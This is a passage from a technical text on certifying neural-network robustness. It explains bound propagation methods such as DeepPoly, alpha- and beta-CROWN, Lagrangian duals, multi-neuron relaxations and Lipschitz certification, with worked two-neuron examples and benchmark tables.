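DeepPoly certified far more images than DeepZ on the fully connected networks and was also faster, by up to seven times on CIFAR-10. Its advantage was smaller on the convolutional networks, which were trained to help certification. DeepZ certified slightly more images in one row of the table and on a smaller convolutional network at low ε, so neither method is always tighter. DeepPoly was slower on convolutions, taking 331 seconds per image against 46 in the last row, because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others and DeepZ's zonotopes make better use of this sparsity.

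DeepPoly also gave the first proof that a network tolerates rotations with interpolation, for one image of the digit 3 turned by any angle from −45° to 65°. The proof failed with a single box around all the rotated images, but succeeded after Singh and colleagues cut the range into 220 pieces of half a degree and built the box for each piece from 300 smaller ones, which took about eight minutes in all. DeepG, described in the section on input sets, later replaced the boxes with linear bounds on each pixel, which DeepPoly can substitute back to the rotation angle.

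## Optimizing the linear bounds

CROWN and DeepPoly set the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule that does not depend on how the slope affects the output bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes to make the output bound as tight as possible.

### Any slope is sound

The lower line h ≥ αz is valid for every slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Every choice of slopes therefore gives a valid bound. On the two-neuron example network, with a separate slope for each neuron, the lower bound is

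y ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ = (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ ≥ −2·max(α₁, α₂)

α-CROWN improves the slopes by projected gradient ascent.

1. Run back-substitution with the current slopes and find the input that minimizes the resulting linear function.
2. Compute the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Take a step uphill and clip each slope to [0, 1].
4. Keep the best bound so far, and stop when it proves the property or no longer improves.

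CROWN starts the example at α₁ = α₂ = 1, where the lower bound is −2. The worst input has x₁ = −1, and x₂ has coefficient zero, so we can take x₂ = 0. The gradient of the bound with respect to each slope is that neuron's pre-activation at this input, which is −1. With a step size of 1/4, the bound rises from −2 to −1.5, −1, −0.5 and then 0, which is exact. The upper bound stays at 3 because it uses only the upper edges of the triangles, which l and u determine completely.

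A verifier can often stop before the slopes reach their best values. In the earlier classifier, the margin h₂ + 1 has the lower bound 1 − 2α, so any slope α below 1/2 certifies the prediction.

### Multipliers on the layer constraints

Lagrangian duality, a standard technique in optimization, leads to the same bounds and shows how far slopes alone can improve them. In the example, the network requires z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Suppose we drop these two constraints, let each z_j take any value in [−2, 2], and add a term that vanishes whenever the constraints hold:

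y ≤ max over x and z of Σ_j ( ReLU(z_j) + m_j(w_j·x − z_j) )

Here w_j·x is the formula for neuron j's pre-activation, and m_j is a multiplier. Each input, paired with its true pre-activations, is still a candidate and still contributes exactly y, so the maximum is at least the true maximum for any choice of multipliers. This property is called weak duality.

The maximum now splits into separate problems for the input and for each neuron. If both multipliers equal m, with m between 0 and 1, each neuron contributes the larger of 2m (at z = −2) and 2 − 2m (at z = 2), and the input contributes 2m:

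y ≤ 2·max(2m, 2 − 2m) + 2m

Setting m = 0 gives 4, the IBP bound. Setting m = 1/4 gives 3.5, m = 1/2 gives CROWN's bound of 3, and m = 1 gives 6. No choice gives less than 3, even with unequal multipliers.

The same steps give −2·max(m₁, m₂) for the lower bound, so the multipliers there are the slopes α. In a deeper network, a neuron's multiplier is its coefficient in the back-substitution times the slope of the line that replaces it, up to a sign convention. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to show that Fast-Lin and CROWN each evaluate a dual problem at a single point, usually not the optimal one.

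Multipliers can also lie outside [0, 1]. CROWN's lower line must pass through the origin, which limits its slope, but a steeper line is valid if we lower it enough. For example, ReLU(z) ≥ 1.5z − 1 for z in [−2, 2]. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use this freedom to verify neural controllers. They enclose the equations of motion between piecewise-linear surfaces, pick any slopes for a plane, and shift it until it lies below the lower surface at every grid point. They point out that gradient methods can then tune the slopes, as in α-CROWN.

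### Three dual problems and their solvers

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) starts from the linear program that has a triangle at every unstable neuron. It shows that the dual of this program is a network that runs backwards from the output through the transposed weight matrices. At an unstable neuron, the dual network multiplies a positive value by u/(u − l) and a negative one by a free parameter α in [0, 1]. Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u − l), so a single backward pass gives the bound. They needed a fast bound because they computed it throughout training. One of their convolutional networks for MNIST has a provable error below 5.8% for ε = 0.1.

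α in this dual network can be optimized, but Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that the problem is not convex. They instead leave the ReLU exact and put one set of multipliers on the linear layers and another on the equations h = ReLU(z). Their upper bound is a convex function of the multipliers, which can take any values, so a subgradient method (gradient descent for functions with kinks) can approach the best bound from any starting point. The method only requires solving a one-dimensional problem for each activation and maximizing linear functions over the input set, so it also handles non-convex input sets, such as all images in which at most k pixels change by up to ε. Over that set, a linear function is maximized by changing the k pixels with the largest weights.

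Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, give each pre-activation two copies, one computed by the layer below and one entering the ReLU above, and put a multiplier on the difference between the copies. The derivation for the two-neuron example has this form. The decomposition needs one multiplier per neuron, while the dual by Dvijotham and colleagues needs two. For each unstable neuron, the solver only has to compare the three corners of the triangle.

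Bunel and colleagues prove that, for the same multipliers on the linear layers, their bound is at least as tight as that of Dvijotham and colleagues. In the example, the decomposition gives a bound of 3 when m = 1/2. The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues also gives 3 if the multipliers on h = ReLU(z) equal 1, but it gives 5 if they equal 1/2.

The simpler of their two solvers moves each multiplier in proportion to the difference between the copies. At m = 1/4 in the example, the worst value entering each ReLU is 2, while the worst input, (1, 0), produces pre-activations of 1. A step size of 1/4 then raises m to 1/2 and lowers the bound from 3.5 to 3. The other solver, a proximal method, adds a penalty on the squared difference. Each iteration then takes more computation, but a formula gives the best step size within the iteration.

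All these methods can stop at any time with a valid bound. A linear-program solver that works through feasible points cannot, because the true maximum may be higher than the best value it has found. Solvers based on the dual simplex method can stop early, but each iteration takes a long time. Bunel and colleagues found that stopping the commercial solver Gurobi early made its bounds much worse without reducing the running time by a comparable amount.

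They also compared the dual solvers inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks. To give each solver about the same running time, they used 260 iterations for the dual by Dvijotham and colleagues, 160 for the simpler decomposition solver and 100 for the proximal one. The simpler decomposition solver reduced the average verification time by 12% to 23%. The proximal solver saved only another 1% to 3%, so it may not be worth the extra code.

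### Why the duals agree

Salman and colleagues prove in two steps that the best bound from the dual by Dvijotham and colleagues is no tighter than the triangle relaxation's, even though the dual keeps the exact ReLU.

- Take any relaxation that encloses each activation between a convex lower function and a concave upper one. Its optimal value equals that of its dual if both functions have limited steepness (a finite Lipschitz constant) between the pre-activation bounds.
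- The dual of the exact problem has the same optimal value as the dual of the tightest layer-wise convex relaxation. This requires the activation to be "non-interactive", which roughly means that no two outputs of the layer share an input.

ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over separate windows meet these conditions. Both results also assume a convex input set and compare methods that use the same fixed pre-activation bounds. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) prove in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that the decomposition also reaches this value for ReLU networks.

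A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull. Once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron's problem is to maximize a linear function of z and h over the graph of the ReLU. The maximum over the triangle is at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph.

In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) go beyond the best layer-wise relaxation. Within the Lagrangian decomposition, they use zonotopes, which preserve some of the dependence between neurons in a layer. They report tighter bounds than linear programming in less time.

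### Optimizing the pre-activation bounds too

The theorems assume fixed pre-activation bounds, but those bounds also depend on slopes. In the larger example from the previous section, using slope 1 for the first layer's lower lines raised the bound on the output o from 5.5 to 6. With the resulting pre-activation bounds, a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation at every neuron also returns 6.

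The final substitution uses only upper lines, so changing the first-layer slopes does not affect it while the pre-activation bounds stay fixed. But the slopes do affect the upper bound on the second-layer pre-activation z₄. If both slopes equal a, that bound is 1 + 2a for a ≥ 1/2 and 2 for smaller a. The bound on o is 4.5 plus half the bound on z₄. Reducing a from 1 to 3/4 lowers the bound on o from 6 to 5.75, and any a of 1/2 or less lowers it to 5.5.

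α-CROWN makes these improvements by letting the gradient flow through the computation of l and u. A linear program cannot treat l and u as variables because the triangle's upper edge, u(z − l)/(u − l), is not linear in them. In a test by Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN soon overtook a linear program built from unoptimized pre-activation bounds. A new linear program built from the optimized bounds was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

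Solving two further linear programs for every hidden neuron gives the tightest pre-activation bounds possible with the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

Joint optimization can involve many slopes because each of a hidden neuron's two bounds can have its own slopes for all earlier layers. A network with five hidden layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each can have 20 million slopes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduces this number to 20,000 by sharing one set of slopes among all the neurons of a layer. Sharing may loosen the bounds, but they remain sound because any slopes are valid.

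### Multipliers for split constraints

When branch and bound splits a neuron, plain back-substitution still optimizes each case over the whole input set, including inputs that belong to the other case. In the two-neuron example, if both neurons are on, then y = 2x₁. Its minimum over the box is −2, at x₁ = −1, where the neurons cannot both be on. This bound is worse than the 0 that α-CROWN gives without splitting.

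β-CROWN, the method by Wang and colleagues, adds a multiplier β_j ≥ 0 for each split neuron:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

Both expressions in brackets are non-negative for every input in this case, so subtracting them keeps the lower bound valid. With β₁ = β₂ = 0 the bound is −2, and with β₁ = β₂ = 1 it is 0, which is exact. For a neuron that is off, β-CROWN adds β_j z_j instead. In a deep network, the method changes the coefficient of z_j by β_j and then continues substituting as usual, so a pass takes about as much computation as a pass of CROWN.

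Without these multipliers, branch and bound may never finish. Xu and colleagues give the example f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], where the two ReLUs are separate neurons. The function is always 0, so f ≥ 0 is true. But in the case where the first neuron is off and the second is on, plain back-substitution gives f = −x ≥ −1, and there is no neuron left to split. α-CROWN needs a linear-program solver for such cases. The β multipliers encode x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 and raise the bound to 0. If no input satisfies a case's constraints, the multipliers can raise the lower bound without limit, which lets the verifier detect that the case is empty.

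Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed pre-activation bounds and the best α and β, the β-CROWN bound equals the optimum of the linear program with split constraints. They also optimize the pre-activation bounds jointly with α and β, so the β-CROWN bound can be tighter than that of the linear program.

### How many steps, and on which layers

Xu and colleagues took 100 gradient steps for the first bound on the whole input set and 10 for each subproblem, stopping early once a subproblem was proved or its bound stopped improving. Bunel and colleagues started each subproblem from the multipliers of the problem it was split from, which also reduces the number of steps needed.

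Bunel and colleagues optimized their multipliers with Adam, reducing the learning rate linearly from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ for a single bound, or from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ within branch and bound. Slopes need a higher learning rate if the optimizer runs for only a few steps. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so moving a slope from 1 to 0 takes about 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 but 100 at 0.01.

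The first hidden layer's pre-activation bounds are already exact and need no optimization. Whether to optimize later layers' bounds depends on the time available. Each step of joint optimization recomputes every pre-activation bound. In the previous section's example with ten hidden layers, a hundred passes from the outputs take less than a quarter of the computation of one such step, not counting gradients. A reasonable plan is to optimize all the bounds jointly at the start, then optimize only the output bound's slopes and multipliers in most subproblems.

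Xu and colleagues ran branch and bound on the easier properties of one CIFAR-10 network. It took an average of 587 seconds with unoptimized slopes and 12 seconds with optimized ones. A linear-program solver took 522 seconds, so the fast bounds didn't help until the slopes were optimized. The next table, from Wang and colleagues, gives average times and the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit, for 100 properties per network. All four verifiers use the same basic rule for choosing which neuron to split.

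| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program solver | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 808 s, 20% | 506 s, 10% | 266 s, 4% |
| α-CROWN | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6 s, 0% |

The times for the first three methods come from their own developers, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. But β-CROWN also had the fewest timeouts on every network. In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still described joint optimization of α and β with branch and bound as the state of the art for standalone networks.

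An attack bound shows whether further optimization is worthwhile. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN certified 15.8% of images, and β-CROWN with splitting certified 72.7% in about seven seconds per image. The attack bound was 73.2%, so at most 0.5 percentage points remained to be gained. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, CROWN already certified 24.1% and the attack bound was 24.8%, so a perfect verifier could add only 0.7 percentage points.

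For small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues found it better to spend most of the time on the pre-activation bounds, and gave 80% of the time budget to an exact solver that tightened some of them before any splitting. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, this approach certified 69.9% of images in an average of 102 seconds, compared with 16.0% for CROWN in under a second.

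## Relaxing several neurons together

A separate triangle for each neuron gives at best an upper bound of 3 on the output of the two-neuron example network, whose true maximum is 2. The triangles use only the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂, which are both [−2, 2]. But as the section on intervals showed, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. Adding this joint constraint is enough to prove y < 2.5.

A slightly stronger constraint fits more easily into back-substitution. For a ReLU, |z| = 2h − z, and putting this into |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2 gives

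h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1

The upper edges of the two triangles add up to the same expression with 2 in place of 1. Substituting the inputs now gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. This constraint and the four lower edges of the triangles describe the tightest convex enclosure of both neurons over the region |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2.

### What separate relaxation costs

Salman and colleagues ran the 22 processor-years of linear programs from the previous section to measure how much certification suffers when a verifier relaxes each neuron separately. They compared the best possible triangle bound with mixed-integer programming, which keeps each ReLU exact by adding a variable that can only be 0 or 1. For each method, the table gives the share of MNIST test images that were misclassified or uncertified at ε = 0.1. It also gives the share for which an attack succeeded. Both networks have two hidden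 layers of 100 neurons.

| Method | Trained on attacks | Trained with Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with fixed slopes | 71.3% | 18.3% |
| Best triangle relaxation | 61.6% | 17.2% |
| Mixed-integer programming, one-hour limit | 34.4% | 14.5% |
| Attack | 15.9% | 13.4% |

For the network trained on attacks, at least 27% of the test images are provably robust, but no bound that uses one triangle per neuron can prove it, however well a verifier optimizes the bound. The true error may be well below 34.4%, because the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on some images. The other network's training had already made its linear bounds tight, so there was little room to improve them.

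Salman and colleagues also compared certified ℓ∞ radii with the radii at which an attack succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They attribute it partly to the relaxation treating a layer's pre-activations as a box, as in the example above, and partly to loose bounds in early layers loosening the later ones. The barrier does not apply to semidefinite relaxations, which a later section covers.

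### Small groups within a layer

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which relaxes k ReLUs in the same layer jointly. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) extended the idea to more groups and to other activation functions. PRIMA works in five steps.

1. Choose overlapping groups of k neurons in a layer, usually with k between 3 and 5.
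2. For each group, bound every sum of pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 constraints, which enclose the group's pre-activations in a shape called an octahedron.
3. Cut the octahedron wherever a pre-activation is zero. Within each piece, every ReLU in the group is linear.
4. Enclose all the pieces, with their outputs attached, in one convex shape with 2k dimensions, and write that shape as linear constraints.
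5. Add the constraints from all groups to a linear program and solve it for the output bound.

For the example network, k = 2 and step 2 has eight constraints. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, the four diagonal constraints are equivalent to |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. Cutting this diamond along both axes gives four triangles, whose corners are (0, 0), (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Appending the outputs to each corner gives five points in four dimensions, and the joint constraint above defines one face of their convex hull.

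Most of the extra computation is in step 4. k-ReLU computes the exact convex hull for each group, which takes exponential time in the group size, so it can handle only a limited number of small groups. PRIMA builds an approximate but still sound hull from lower-dimensional pieces. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, and PRIMA can process up to 100 times as many groups.

No verifier can use every group of neurons. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 groups of three. PRIMA partitions the layer into sets, then picks groups within each set so that no two share more than a chosen number of neurons. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* points out that users must set these parameters by trial and error, and that some groups are redundant because the constraints from other groups already imply theirs.

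PRIMA certified up to 14% more images than earlier verifiers on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a self-driving network with over 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

### All the inputs of one neuron

A joint constraint does not have to involve several ReLUs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relax one ReLU at a time, but relate its output to all its inputs rather than only to their weighted sum. In the example, x₁ ≤ 1 implies h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, and x₂ ≤ 1 implies h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁. The triangle's upper edge, h₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, is only the average of these two bounds. The second neuron similarly satisfies h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding this to the first bound gives

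y ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2

This is also exact, although no constraint involves both neurons. It gets below 3 because it uses the bounds on x₁ and x₂ themselves, which a triangle discards.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive every constraint needed for the tightest convex enclosure of one neuron whose inputs lie in a box. A neuron with two inputs needs at most two such upper bounds, but one with 100 inputs can need about 5 × 10³⁰. A verifier therefore generates them only when they are useful. Given a candidate solution of the relaxed problem, it looks for the upper bound that the candidate violates most:

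1. Measure how far each input has moved from the end of its range that lowers the pre-activation towards the end that raises it, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, smallest first.
3. Go down the list, setting each input to its lowering end while the rest stay at their raising ends, and stop just before the pre-activation would become negative.
4. The inputs set so far enter the new bound with their full weights. The next input gets a partial weight, and the others drop out.

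For the first neuron at (1, 0), the fractions are 1 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, so x₂ comes first. The pre-activation reaches zero after one step, which gives h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The bound is 1 at this input, so it excludes the triangle's value of 1.5. Sorting dominates the running time, but a more careful version takes linear time.

OptC2V adds these constraints to a linear program in three rounds. FastC2V keeps ordinary back-substitution, but after one backward pass it reconstructs the worst-case values of all neurons and replaces any upper line for which another constraint is tighter at those values. The table compares both methods with others on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. kPoly is the verifier that uses k-ReLU.

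| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | kPoly | OptC2V | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 441 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 506 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 | 274 | 242 | 347 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 | 691 | 743 | 736 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 | 390 | 373 | 399 | 398 | 482 |

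FastC2V verified more images than the full triangle linear program on every network except the large convolutional one. One well-chosen upper line per neuron can therefore verify more images than an exact solution with the usual triangles. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly took 6 seconds per image, FastC2V 57, the linear program 2,825 and OptC2V 3,451. kPoly's reported times range from 40 seconds to 8 minutes, but they were measured on different hardware.

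OptC2V treats the inputs of each neuron as independent, while kPoly accounts for dependence between neurons in a layer, so combining them could give tighter bounds than either alone. The large gaps to the attack bound on the first three networks leave room for improvement.

### Cutting planes from any layer

All the constraints so far concern one layer or two adjacent ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, allow a constraint to involve neurons from any layers. They start from the mixed-integer formulation, in which each unstable ReLU has an indicator s that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

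h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ us,  h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s can take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints reduce to the triangle. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that holds for every solution with whole-number indicators but rules out some fractional solutions. It tightens the relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network.

Their method, GCP-CROWN, handles cuts in the way that β-CROWN handles splits. Each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0, which gradient ascent adjusts together with the slopes. In the example, we can use the joint constraint from the start of this section as the cut:

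y ≤ h₁ + h₂ + β( (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 − h₁ − h₂ )

The bracket is never negative for real inputs, so the bound is valid for every β ≥ 0. For β between 0 and 1, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their upper lines gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 − β, which is at most 3 − β. Raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the bound from CROWN's 3 to the exact value of 2. A cut can also contain indicators, which CROWN and β-CROWN leave out, so Zhang and colleagues had to derive new propagation rules from the dual of the linear program.

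To find cuts, Zhang and colleagues run the commercial solver CPLEX with its branching switched off. CPLEX runs on CPUs while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. Until the first cuts arrive, GCP-CROWN behaves like β-CROWN, so a slow solver does not delay the search. CPLEX generates cuts only for the original problem, which keeps them valid in every subproblem. They also change the search order so that the easiest subproblems come first, leaving the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

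On the base CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, GCP-CROWN finished all 100 properties in an average of 4 seconds each. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3%, even with a better splitting rule than in the earlier comparison. The cuts reduced the average number of branches from about 208,000 to 2,600. On the deep network, which was already easy for β-CROWN, the time fell only from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds.

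A harder benchmark from the 2021 verification competition has 30 properties, three of which an attack disproved. GCP-CROWN proved 23, compared with 11 for the best competition entries and 10 for MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with constraints on groups of neurons within a layer. On a CIFAR-10 network where an attack showed that verified accuracy could be at most 53.0%, PRIMA reached 37.5%, β-CROWN 41.5% and GCP-CROWN 47.5%. Both comparisons favour combining cuts with branching over a richer relaxation of each layer, though some of the difference may come from faster implementations. GCP-CROWN is designed for ReLU networks, and extending it to activations that are not piecewise linear is not straightforward.

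### Two or three neurons in the whole network

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation by generating joint constraints for only two or three neurons. Branch and bound methods already use heuristic rules to estimate which neuron's relaxation loosens the bounds most, so that they can split that neuron. Shmuel and Katz adapt such a rule to score every unstable neuron, then select the top two or three neurons in the layer with the highest total score.

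The method then fixes the coefficients of each constraint and computes only its constant. For two neurons, one of the constraints has the form

(h₁ − a₁z₁) + (h₂ − a₂z₂) ≤ d

where a₁ and a₂ are the slopes of the neurons' upper lines. Others use the lower lines or different signs. For each choice of lines, there are 4 sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why the method stops at three. To find d, it bounds the left side separately for every combination of on and off neurons and keeps the largest result. In the example both slopes are 1/2, and the four combinations give x₁, x₂, −x₂ and −x₁. None exceeds 1, so d = 1, which is the joint constraint again. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the bounds on individual neurons.

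Shmuel and Katz added this step to the Marabou verifier, running it once before the search and using DeepPoly afterwards. They tested it on 344 robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone and 301 with partial relaxation. A version that generated joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94, because it spent too long on the first bounds. On one network with products and a softmax, however, that version solved all 36 queries while partial relaxation solved 29, so a small group is not always enough. Many easy queries also took longer with the extra step. The experiments did not include PRIMA or GCP-CROWN.

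### Functions that triangles cannot bound exactly

Two networks can compute the same function and have different bounds, but better training or a different architecture cannot get around the barrier even for the maximum of two numbers. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every input box. Triangle bounds can be exact for any convex piecewise linear function of one variable, whereas interval arithmetic already fails on |x|, as an earlier section explained.

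The obvious network is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On [0, 1]², the pre-activation lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle gives

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2

This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), where the true value is 1. The proof reduces every other network to this one. A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so some point on the line x₁ = x₂ has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either switches exactly on that line or does not switch. Within that neighbourhood, a network with a single ReLU can replace the whole network without loosening its triangle bounds. The network above is the only single-ReLU network that computes the maximum, and its bound is too loose. The failure is surprising because the maximum increases with both inputs, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range.

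Including the neuron's inputs in the relaxation removes the error. If h is the ReLU's output, then h ≤ 1 − x₂ on [0, 1]², so x₂ + h ≤ 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) applies this relaxation to nested pairs, such as max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃), to bound the maximum of any number of inputs in [0, 1] exactly. k-ReLU still returns a bound of 1.5 for two inputs, because the network has only one unstable neuron and so no group to relax.

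### Why larger groups are not enough

Mao and colleagues also prove that joint relaxation cannot be exact for every network, even if it encloses each whole layer in its tightest convex shape. Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If both first-layer neurons are on, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂ ≥ 1. If either neuron is off, its term equals 1, so the output is again at least 1. The exact minimum is therefore 1.

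The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give (u₁, u₂) the values (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex enclosure of the first layer must contain the midpoint of these values, (1, 1), where the output is 0. The constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point, because they relate each layer only to the next and (1, 1) is a valid input to the rest of the network. The relaxed minimum is therefore at most 0, so no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can prove that the output exceeds 0.5. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error to at least 1,000.

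Constraints that span several layers could remove the point, but the same problem returns in deeper networks. Suppose a relaxation can jointly enclose any run of layers up to 90% of the network's depth. We can separate the two halves of the example with layers that only copy their input, adding enough of them that no such run contains both halves. Mao and colleagues prove the result for every fraction below 100% and extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks. Enclosing the whole network at once would be exact, but it is no easier than the original verification problem. All their proofs have computer-checked versions in Lean.

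### Rewriting the network or splitting the inputs

Exact bounds are still possible if we change the network or divide the problem. If we know a network's exact minimum and maximum on an input set, we can append a few ReLUs that clip the output to that range. This leaves the function unchanged on the input set and keeps the relaxed output within the range. Mao and colleagues use this construction to prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has a ReLU network with exact joint bounds on a given input set. The construction doesn't help with verification, because we need to know the exact minimum and maximum to build the clip.

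Clipping also works with much weaker bounds. On [0, 1]², plain intervals give the exact range of 1 − ReLU(1 − v), where v is the output of the network for the maximum. This is consistent with the theorem by Baader and colleagues, because the theorem is about one network being exact on every box, and the clip fits only one input set. The joint relaxation of x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a clearer advantage over triangles, because it is exact on every box without changing the network.

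Splitting the input set does not require knowing the answer. A layer-by-layer joint relaxation is exact on a piece of the input set if the values the piece produces form a convex shape after every layer. Three pieces are enough to prove the minimum of 1 in the example above: one where the second neuron is off, one where only the second is on, and one where both are on. Their values of (u₁, u₂) form two line segments and a triangle. None of these shapes contains (1, 1), and the lower bound on each piece is 1.

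Branch and bound produces such pieces by splitting on neurons. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more final pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and they describe a network for which it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. They count the pieces needed to make every bound certain to be exact. A verifier that has to prove only one property can stop splitting most pieces earlier, so the saving may be smaller in practice. Each piece also takes longer to bound with the tighter relaxation.

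## Bounds for Euclidean perturbations from semidefinite programs and Lipschitz constants

Linear bound propagation accepts a Euclidean ball as its input set, but it uses the ball's shape only at the end, when it maximizes a linear function over the inputs. At each hidden layer, it bounds each neuron's pre-activation with a separate interval. If the pre-activations of n neurons fill a ball, these intervals form a box that reaches √n times as far from the center as the ball does, just as a box around the input ball extends beyond it by the square root of its dimension.

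In the two-neuron example network, the first layer scales all lengths by √2, so it maps the unit disc of inputs to a disc of radius √2 in (z₁, z₂). The upper edges of the triangles must also hold at the corner (√2, √2) of the square around that disc, even though no input maps to that corner. They therefore gave only the bound y ≤ x₁ + √2 earlier, which allows y to reach about 2.41, although its exact maximum is 2.

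The gap between the box and ball bounds grows with the width of the layer. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, an upper bound on a sum of ReLUs requires a bound on Σ|z_j|. For n neurons and a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, this sum can reach nρ on the smallest box containing the ball, but only √n·ρ on the ball itself.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons. At a Euclidean radius of 8/255, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of 200 test images. β-CROWN verified only 5%, even with almost five minutes of splitting per image. Multiplying together one Lipschitz constant per layer verified 47.5% and took about a second for the whole network.

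### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant

Those numbers are Lipschitz constants. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′

Suppose f(x) is the vector of class scores. The margin f_c(x) − f_k(x) is the dot product of f(x) with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so moving the input by ε lowers the margin by at most √2·Lε. The prediction is therefore safe throughout the ball if

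f_c(x) − f_k(x) > √2·L·ε for every rival class k

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) give this condition in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Once the Lipschitz constant L is known, certifying an image takes one ordinary evaluation of the network. Dividing the smallest margin by √2·L then gives a certified radius.

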